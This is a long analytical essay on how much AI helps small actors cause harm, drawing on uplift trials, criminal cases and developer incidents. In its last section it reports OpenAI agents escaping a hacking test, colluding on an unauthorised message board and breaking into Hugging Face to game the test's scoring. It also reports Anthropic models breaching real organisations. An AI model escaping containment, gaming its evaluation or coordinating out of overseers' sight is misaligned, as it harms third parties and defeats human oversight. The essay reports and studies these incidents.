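### Agents built on other people's models

In April 2023 an anonymous person gave an AI agent the goals of destroying humanity and gaining power, and published videos of the results. The agent, ChaosGPT, ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that lets OpenAI's models plan and carry out a series of steps. ChaosGPT searched the web for information about nuclear weapons, tried unsuccessfully to enlist another AI agent, and posted threats on Twitter, which suspended its account.

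Running ChaosGPT took only a little programming and the fees for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have ended the experiment by closing the user's account. ChaosGPT did no known damage because the model could not do what its user asked. The safeguards did not stop the user from running the agent, so a more capable agent with the same instructions could have been dangerous.

OpenClaw is a much more useful agent, and its problems came from carelessness. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it as a personal project in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, connects to a model of the user's choice, and can read files, send messages and run programs. It became extremely popular in January 2026, before anyone had made it reliably secure. Security researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take control of the agent if its user opened a malicious link. Attackers also uploaded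 hundreds of harmful add-ons to a public library of extensions for the agent.

In late January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where agents, most of them running OpenClaw, could post and reply to one another. He said AI had written all the code. The security company Wiz soon found that anyone on the internet could access Moltbook's database. The database held about 1.5 million access keys for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An outsider could also have changed posts that thousands of agents were reading, and some of those agents had access to their owners' email and files. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's report.

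Neither Steinberger nor Schlicht intended harm, and both fixed faults after others pointed them out. A company with a security team would probably have found an open database before launch. The developers of the underlying models could have refused to serve OpenClaw, but most of its users were doing legitimate work, and users could have switched to an open-weight model.

### Two programs that outran their authors

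Small groups have done a lot of damage before by releasing programs that spread by themselves. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show weaknesses in computer security without disrupting anyone's work.

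Morris designed the program to check whether a computer already had a copy. He worried that administrators would block it by faking the answer, so he made it install another copy one time in seven regardless. That was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until many stopped working. When Morris realised what was happening, a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so congested that it arrived too late for many people. A common estimate is that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

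In 2016 three college-age Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, created the Mirai botnet with criminal intent. Their program took over poorly protected cameras, routers and other devices and used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. At the end of September Jha published its code on a forum, apparently so that having a copy would no longer be evidence of having written it.

Other people quickly built their own versions of Mirai. On 21 October someone used one of them to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many Americans could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other major sites for much of the day. Prosecutors did not accuse Mirai's three creators of that attack. All three pleaded guilty to other crimes and avoided prison, partly because they helped the FBI with later cases. Variants of Mirai were still infecting devices years afterwards.

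A published AI model is more like Mirai's code than the Morris worm, because it does nothing until somebody runs it. Its author loses control of it as soon as others have copies. If an agent could copy itself to new machines, a mistake by its author could also spread faster than the correction, as with the worm.

### No release of a frontier model by a small group

None of these small groups released a frontier model of its own. When the Brown students published their copy of GPT-2, NVIDIA had already trained a language model more than five times its size. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were far smaller than GPT-3. Within two weeks of the LLaMA leak, OpenAI introduced GPT-4, a much stronger model. ChaosGPT and many OpenClaw agents used some of the best models available, but those models stayed on their developers' servers.

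The limited harm from these releases is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a small group released a model very good at hacking or biology. Kilcher had to start from GPT-J, but someone who alters an open-weight model today can start from one only months behind the frontier. The cases are also an incomplete sample, because most of these people announced what they had done, while someone who altered a model for a crime would have good reason to keep it secret.

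| Route | Case | People | Money and computing | What followed | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from nothing | Leahy's copy of GPT-2 (2019) | One student | About $43,000 of computing, free from Google | He decided not to publish | Google |
| Training from nothing | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 (2019) | Two students | About $500,000 of computing, free from Google | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Google, at least for a while |
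| Training from nothing | EleutherAI's models (2021–22) | Volunteers, 17 authors for the largest model | Donated money and computing | Wide use in research; GPT-J became the basis of GPT-4chan | Donors of computing |
| Altering an open-weight model | GPT-4chan (2022) | One researcher | Fine-tuning only | Thousands of abusive posts | Hugging Face, after the upload |
| Building an agent | ChaosGPT (2023) | One anonymous user | Fees for OpenAI's models | Threats on Twitter | OpenAI and Twitter |
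| Building an agent | OpenClaw and Moltbook (2026) | One developer each at the start | Personal projects; users paid for the models | Security flaws and exposed private data | Model developers, in part |
| Spreading leaked weights | LLaMA (2023) | An unknown leaker | Almost none; Meta had paid for the training | Copies that Meta could not recall | Meta, before it shared the weights |

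## Trials of how much AI helps a novice do harm

The releases in the previous section show little about what a determined attacker could do with a better model. Researchers can test this more directly by giving novices a task an attacker would need to do and measuring how much better they perform with AI.

In trials published in 2026, AI helped novices a great deal with biology questions on a computer but had little or no effect on their work in a laboratory. Models from 2025 also gave novice hackers little help, though newer models can carry out much of an attack by themselves.

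### Marginal risk and the control group

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six things that an analysis needs before it can show that open-weight models add to a danger:

- a description of the attacker, their resources and their method;
- the risk that exists without open models;
- the defences that already exist;
- evidence of how much open models add to the risk;
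- an estimate of how easily defenders could respond;
- the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. An incomplete analysis may still reach the right conclusion, but it cannot show by itself that open models make society less safe. They also acknowledge that their framework covers only kinds of misuse that people have already thought of, and that it does not weigh the benefits of a release against the harm.

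An uplift trial provides evidence for the fourth item. Suppose that 30 out of 100 novices complete a dangerous task with AI, and 28 out of 100 in a control group complete it with a search engine. AI then accounts for only two of the successes. The control group needs the internet because real attackers have it. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that the more able or determined ones don't all end up in the same group.

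A trial's result can look large or small depending on whether researchers report the relative or the absolute change. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the success rate but adds only one success per 100 people, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds ten.

A trial of this kind measures how much AI helps a novice beyond what the internet already offers. The risk added by releasing one more open-weight model also depends on what existing models can do, so the trial does not measure it.

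### An early exercise without a control group

One exercise lacked this comparison. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as bioterrorists and find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, so it would probably not cause a pandemic today.

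The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The original nearly always refused, while a version that developers had altered for about $200 to answer anything nearly always tried to help. Nobody gathered all the information they needed in one to three hours, though one person came very close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would eventually give many people the means to acquire pandemic viruses, however good the original safeguards were.

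Critics pointed out that, by the paper's own account, the information was already online. Participants could use both the web and the models, and no comparison group used only the web, so the exercise could not show what the models had added. When participants missed a piece of information, the researchers asked the altered model for it and found that it could answer. Critics objected that only someone who already understood the problem would have known what to ask.

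One of the researchers replied that the paper's main claim was about future models. He was unsure whether Llama 2 was more useful than a search engine, since it also misled people with invented facts, and he agreed that a controlled trial would help settle this. A critic then asked why anyone would run a small, uncontrolled experiment on a current model to support a prediction about later ones. The criticism is fair about uplift, but the experiment did show that the original model's refusals gave no protection once someone had altered the weights.

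### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, most laboratory trials of AI help were very short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In it, 153 novices worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts between June and August 2025, for up to 39 four-hour sessions each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques.

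The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to groups. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

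The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

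Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers made many comparisons and excluded dropouts from this one. The AI group also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in the trial in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this type. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

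### How both results can be right

The finding of no significant difference is based on only nine people who finished the tasks. If two more members of the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

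The combined estimate can detect a weaker effect because it uses many more successes, including those of the 95 people who completed the cell-growing task. But its interval still includes no effect. The trial is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not make novices three or more times as successful at this work. It does not show whether AI helped them modestly or not at all.

The same model gives a slightly lower estimate of 1.32 times for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 1,000 similar novices used the same laboratory, about 66 would finish with the internet alone and, by this estimate, about 87 would finish with AI. The true number with AI could plausibly be from 45 to 155.

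AI can also help people with early steps without helping more of them finish. Assembling DNA was one of the hardest tasks, and the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner, but got them right about as often as the other group. With more time, its lead at the intermediate steps might have resulted in more people finishing.

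Part of the problem was how people used the models. Novices often could not tell when an answer was wrong, and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Those who used AI most did no better at growing cells than those who used it least. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

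Even the participants who succeeded had not shown that they could make a virus on their own. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and set each task separately. Someone working at home would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and carry out the whole process without those simplifications.

The newest OpenAI model in the trial, GPT-5, was available for only about the last two weeks of it. By April 2026 anyone could download DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI found to be about as good as GPT-5 in general ability. The trial is therefore a rough guide to what open-weight models offered a novice at that time, assuming the models' knowledge of biology had improved as much as their general ability. It is a much poorer guide to the closed models of late 2026, or to the open models that will match them.

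### Biology on a computer

AI had a much larger effect when novices worked only on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 people in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and more than 17% with AI. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

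On a test of practical problems in virology, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while expert virologists without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison favors the novices. On several tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%.

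AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of problems, where the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that set, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the work, finding the right source. If they are right, much of the benefit of AI comes from finding information that a more skilled searcher could have found without it. Mistakes in the instructions and refusals by some models also affected the result.

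The sample was also effectively smaller than the headcount, because ten people with no scientific background did most of the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet. The other 47 could already program and usually did one task each. About 90% of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, though many of their questions may not have triggered any.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the computer study with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two trials used different people, tasks and measures of success, so comparing 4.16 with 1.42 doesn't show how large the gap is. The direction makes sense, though, because a novice can finish a computer task by copying a correct answer, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the work and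 notice when something goes wrong.

### Planning trials run by developers

AI companies run a cheaper kind of trial, in which people write a plan for a biological attack and specialists grade it. Zhang and colleagues report that tests of this general kind found notable uplift from Anthropic's models, and that this contributed to the company's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The participants in a trial Anthropic reported in 2026 were 33 PhD biologists, so its results are more relevant to skilled attackers than to novices. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

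The company Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. Comparing a new model with one already available comes closer to measuring the marginal risk of its release than comparing AI with the internet does. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people used each model, and the median score was zero for both. With so few people and so many scores of zero, the trial could have missed a real difference between the models.

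Nobody carries out these plans, so a high score shows only that the graders found a plan convincing. The companies also choose the tasks and decide what to publish. A laboratory trial with models from 2026 would be much better evidence, but no published trial of novices appears to have used these models yet. Reflection's laboratory work was still at an early stage.

### Hacking with AI, and AI hacking alone

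Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, so an AI model can do all of the work itself. Researchers therefore test models acting alone, as well as running trials of people who have AI help.

The largest trial with human participants was run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to carry out a series of simulated attacks. Half of them could use AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Most of the measured effects on completing whole attacks could have been due to chance.

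AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills or the motivation to continue. Half of the AI users had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three further attempts. An altered open-weight model would probably have refused less often, so the trial may understate what a person could do with one of equal ability.

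*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study, found a similar effect. A "script kiddie" is slang for an unskilled attacker who relies on other people's tools. The study's 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight simple attacks, and those who had AI help with the code got nearly one step further on average.

Tests of models alone have produced much stronger results. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks: a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute later used to compare open and closed models, and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied a model's computing budget by the same factor, it completed about the same number of additional steps. If a tenfold increase added four steps, a hundredfold increase would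 add eight. The researchers found no point at which these gains stopped, so an attacker with more money can get further with the same model.

Trials with human participants are a better guide than tests of models alone to what a teenager could do with the models of 2025. Those models gave advice, but the user still had to understand it, run the commands and work out why something had failed. When a model can do these things itself, the user's lack of skill matters much less, and tests of models alone become more relevant.

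RAND researchers Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared newer AI agents with people in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking ability far more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. But this comparison supports a claim about novices only if a novice can set up an agent and leave it to work. Skilled researchers set up the agents in these tests, and the UK institute's network has no active defenders. A novice would also have to find a target and break into it, and would then risk arrest.

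Tests of models alone are less informative about biology, where somebody still has to do the physical work.

### Why better trials are hard to run

Researchers cannot ethically ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen or attack a real hospital, so they use safer tasks and assume that success at these predicts success at the dangerous ones. In the laboratory trial, participants made a virus that scientists commonly use to carry genes into cells. An expert can judge how similar this is to making a lethal virus, but researchers cannot test whether the same people would have succeeded at that.

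The tasks also have to be hard enough to resemble an attack, so few people succeed and the trial needs to be very large. If 6.6% succeed with the internet alone, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, and about 1,200 in each group to detect a rise of 1.4 times.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that every test makes assumptions about the attacker, often unstated. It recommends describing the attacker in advance by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. An undergraduate paid by the hour for eight weeks represents one kind of attacker. Someone willing to spend two years on the work, or who has a friend with laboratory experience, might do much better, with or without AI.

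No trial measures how many people want to cause harm, or whether AI changes that number, because the researchers recruit volunteers and give them all the same goal. A researcher on the 2023 exercise suggested that a few hours with a helpful model could persuade someone that a biological attack was feasible, so more people might try.

An uplift figure does not translate directly into a probability of attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to limit the effect, but no trial has tested that judgement.

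Models also improve faster than researchers can test them. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the people who ran the laboratory trial wrote that it took a four-person team over a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still working. He proposed running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run before each launch. If a trial found a danger, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. He noted that this would not work for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

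## Recorded misuse by individuals, and accidents at large companies

Volunteers in a trial don't intend to harm anyone, so trial results need checking against what real offenders have done with AI. Police and company records describe several cases in which one person or a small group used AI to steal data from large organisations. None of these cases has a control group, so it is often hard to tell how much the AI helped. The records also describe some serious accidents, and the worst of those in 2026 happened at the companies that build frontier models.

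### Teenagers who used ChatGPT

Three Japanese boys aged 14, 15 and 16 used their own program to open mobile phone lines in other people's names. According to the police account in The Japan Times (2025), they opened about 2,500 lines with Rakuten Mobile in roughly six months from December 2023. They sold the lines for cryptocurrency worth about ¥7.5 million, or around $20 a line, which they spent at online casinos and on game consoles. One of them said he had wanted attention on social media.

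Accounts of ChatGPT's part in this differ. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) cites local media reports that the boys used it to develop the program. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* says only that it made their scheme more efficient. The fraud also needed stolen passwords, which the boys bought from someone they had met on Telegram. Police found about 3.3 billion logins on their computers.

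A larger theft took place in January 2025. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that a 17-year-old from Osaka used a program he had created with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million membership records from Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés. He announced the attack in advance and described it live on social media. The company had to suspend part of its app, but police had found no sign that anyone had misused the records. The boy admitted the charges and told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun.

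In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, who denies some of the allegations. Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* reports that the program had circulated in a group chat, and that the authorities think others may have joined in, including a boy who was then in sixth grade. If they are right, the case resembles the spread of altered AI models on a small scale, because one able programmer made a tool that others used but could not have made themselves.

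In the same week, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old who had cancelled 46,812 accounts on Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, in less than four hours. He told police he had no grudge against the company. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* says he found the weakness himself and used ChatGPT to create the program. Hiru News quotes him as saying he wrote the original code, but it was slow, so he used ChatGPT to finish the job in another programming language.

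Both Kaikatsu suspects and the Bandai suspect had been programming since elementary school, and the two Kaikatsu suspects had each done well in a cybersecurity competition, so the boys were not beginners when they used ChatGPT. It seems to have saved them time, and perhaps got them past problems that would have made them give up. Teenagers also carried out attacks like these long before chatbots existed. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of 15-year-olds who brought down leading shopping sites. Most of what is known about the AI's contribution comes from the police and the suspects' own statements, and nobody has measured how far the boys would have got without it.

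### One person doing the work of a team

A South Korean case gives a rough idea of how much AI can help someone who already has the skills. In October 2026 police in Seoul said they had caught seven people who allegedly stole 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations, including hospitals and universities. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group used AI tools against 60 of its targets. It attacked the other 30 or so without them, so AI at most tripled the number of victims. The increase was smaller if some of the 60 attacks would have happened anyway.

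Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* reports that the alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old, had worked in penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems to find their weak points. He did not study computing, and the police think he taught himself from blogs and videos.

The group demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations but received almost nothing. Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*, citing the broadcaster SBS, reports that one organisation paid 300,000 won. AI had helped the group steal data, but the group still needed people to telephone the victims, and nearly all of them refused to pay.

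Better evidence about unskilled attackers comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a very small group, who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. Firewalls control what enters and leaves an organisation's network. The attacker then stole complete sets of login details from several organisations and looked for their backup systems, which criminals often do before they lock a victim's files and demand a ransom. AWS does not describe any ransom attack that followed.

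The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the software. AWS thought so much custom software would normally point to a well-funded team. But the campaign worked only against devices with weak passwords and no second login check. When a standard method failed, the attacker could not work out why or find another way in, and moved on to an easier victim. They also left their plans and stolen data on a server that anyone could open, which let AWS reconstruct what they had done.

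This is close to the result of the trials with human participants, in which the AI of 2025 helped people with the first steps of an attack but seldom helped them complete it. A person with little skill can still do a lot of damage with that help by trying a very large number of targets, because only a small share of them need to be badly protected.

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack European political parties, news media and research institutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into the systems of at least 14. The activist stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, as well as student applications, some from minors. They then built a search site on the dark web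 where anyone could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

That is serious harm to many people, and it would once have taken several programmers. It is less clear whether the activist was unskilled, since the campaign exploited a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates studying computing, one of whom had been an intern at a security company.

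Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. It argues that the difference now lies in how well they can organise AI systems to do the work. If so, small actors have gained a lot, because one person can learn to direct several agents more easily than they can recruit several experts. But the sample contains only people Anthropic caught, and the company itself judged how dangerous each one was. The known skills of the Japanese and South Korean suspects also suggest that experience still helps.

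AI can also multiply a small group's output without giving the group much influence. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic found that most of them attracted little response from real readers. In a more worrying case, a small team of freelancers based in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones. They designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. The team tested its code in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that anyone used it in an attack.

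### Biological research that could support weapons

The same Anthropic report describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological work that could also help make weapons. The people involved were working scientists, not lone novices, and several were in state-supported programmes. Anthropic does not claim that they meant to hurt anyone, and by its account none of the cases led to a finished weapon or a release.

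In one case, a researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it can also create a dangerous strain. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this type of request, so the researcher could use only weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis, study design and writing.

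The filters made less difference in other cases. A customer of an unofficial reseller had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins with little interruption, because Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction. The company says it cannot reliably tell an expert's intent from their questions.

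Refusals and bans also did not always stop the work. In another case, a service gave virologists covert access to American models. When Claude refused a request, the service sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service in May 2026, but its operator returned within days.

These disclosures show that government-linked laboratories want to use frontier models and will go to some trouble to get access. They are weak evidence about what two teenagers could do, since the teenagers would not have a laboratory, live samples or years of training. The disclosures also come only from Anthropic, which withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its judgement. Anthropic uses the cases to argue that only vetted users should get the most powerful biological abilities, a policy that suits its business of selling closed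 models. To its credit, it also reports that a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

No major terrorist attack appears to have depended on AI so far. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, October 2026) treats the first one as still to come, whether biological, chemical or carried out by hacking.

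### Abuse imagery made with open image models

The clearest large-scale harm from openly available weights is their use to produce sexual abuse images of children. Casper and colleagues report that altered versions of open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making such images artificially. They cite work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material online and has it removed. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had already judged image generators more harshly than language models.

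All three parts of the worry about small actors apply here. The capability has spread, since image generators are cheap to train and can run on a home computer. One person can do harm with it without a laboratory, materials or accomplices. Very little prevents its use. Making these images is a crime in many countries, but the police first have to learn that somebody has made them.

The skill needed to alter a model has also been a weak barrier here, because most users only had to download a version someone else had altered.

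Developers widely accept that abuse images should be kept out of training data, but this may not be enough. Casper and colleagues list it as an unsolved problem whether a model can acquire a harmful ability from data that filters have passed as harmless. For example, an image generator that has learned to draw children and, separately, naked adults might be able to combine the two.

Abuse imagery does not show that language models will follow the same course, because an image is the whole harmful product, while a language model's advice about a virus is only a small part of what an attacker needs. The comparison is closer for fraud and some kinds of hacking, where a computer can also do most or all of the work.

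### What the record leaves out

Almost every case of hacking and biological misuse described above involved a closed commercial model, but that does not mean offenders avoid open ones. The public knows about the biological cases partly because Anthropic could watch its own users, as CBS News notes, and nobody can publish a similar report on models that people run at home.

Suppose that criminals carry out 100 operations with closed models and 100 with open ones. If investigators discover 80% of the closed-model operations and 5% of the open-model ones, the record will contain 80 cases with closed models and five with open ones. A reader would conclude that 94% of misuse involved closed models, when the true share was 50%.

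There are some signs of misuse that goes unrecorded. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common term for models that no longer refuse requests, although many of their users may have harmless reasons for wanting one. Some of the people Anthropic caught were already using other tools alongside Claude. A Chinese military researcher connected his software to a model on his own network, and a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had also built a simulation toolkit that no longer needed Claude. When Anthropic bans such people, it may no longer be able to see what they do.

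Monitoring of closed models has gaps too. The French-speaking activist spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' rightful owners. Anthropic often cannot see what happens after someone uses its model, and has to rely on news reports and other companies to learn whether an operation succeeded.

Other biases make the recorded cases look worse than ordinary misuse. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Newspapers are more likely to cover a theft if the suspect used ChatGPT, even for a minor part of the work. And people who get caught are probably less careful than those who don't. For example, the Kaikatsu suspect commented live on his crime, and the firewall attacker left the evidence on an open server.

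The gap in the record matters less for disasters. An attack that killed many people or shut down a power grid would be obvious, even if investigators never found out which model the attackers used. So the record probably misses many small crimes and failed attempts with open-weight models, as well as preparations for larger attacks, but it is unlikely to have missed a catastrophe.

### Break-ins by the developers' own agents

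In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when the agents escaped the test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, breaking into its servers between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

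No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they had been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked more than to steal the answers. This is an extreme form of a familiar problem in AI training, in which a system seeks a high score in ways its developers did not intend. It led to a break-in because the barriers around the test failed and the agents were good enough at hacking to get into a well-known company.

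Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then moved to contain them. In August the company announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September.

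Anthropic had similar accidents on a smaller scale. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had broken into three real organisations since April because staff had set up tests incorrectly. One of the models, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's threat report found no outside hacker misusing a model of the Mythos class, the company's most powerful, between December 2025 and August 2026. The known harm from hacking by models of this class over much the same period came from Anthropic's own testing.

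These accidents seriously weaken the view that AI is safe as long as only a few large companies have it. Large developers have the most capable models, deliberately test the most dangerous abilities, and run far more agents than a hobbyist could. The formula for the unilateralist's curse uses the number of people who make separate decisions, but the risk of these accidents depends more on the number of agent runs.

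Suppose each run of a powerful agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in a break-in. A company that does 10,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one break-in, and a hobbyist who does ten has a 0.1% chance. But a thousand of these hobbyists would together face the same 63% chance as the company. If they took fewer precautions and the chance per run were ten times as high, at least one break-in would be almost certain. Concentrating AI in a few companies therefore reduces accidents only if those companies are more careful on each run, or do fewer runs in total, than the people they replace.

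Nobody knows whether large developers or small actors are more careful. In the breaches, two of the richest developers failed at containment, a basic precaution for this type of test. This is not evidence that small actors would do better, because a hobbyist whose agent got into someone else's server might never notice or report it. Small actors have also had weaker agents until now, and OpenClaw's record suggests that many people will connect a capable agent to their email and files before anyone has made it secure.

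After an accident, a large company is easier to deal with than an anonymous individual. OpenAI could stop its agents, give outside investigators the records and halt its training, and Congress knew whom to question. If somebody had run 1,200 similar agents anonymously on rented machines, Hugging Face might have repelled the attack without learning who was behind it, and that person could have started again the next day.

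## What forecasters expect

No major AI-enabled attack is on record, so estimates of how likely one is depend on judgement. In a 2025 study, experts put the yearly risk of a deadly human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. They thought it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a written test, which AI had already done by the time the study came out. A second panel, questioned later, still put the risk at about 0.3%.

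### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters" how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The superforecasters were generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest knew one of the two.

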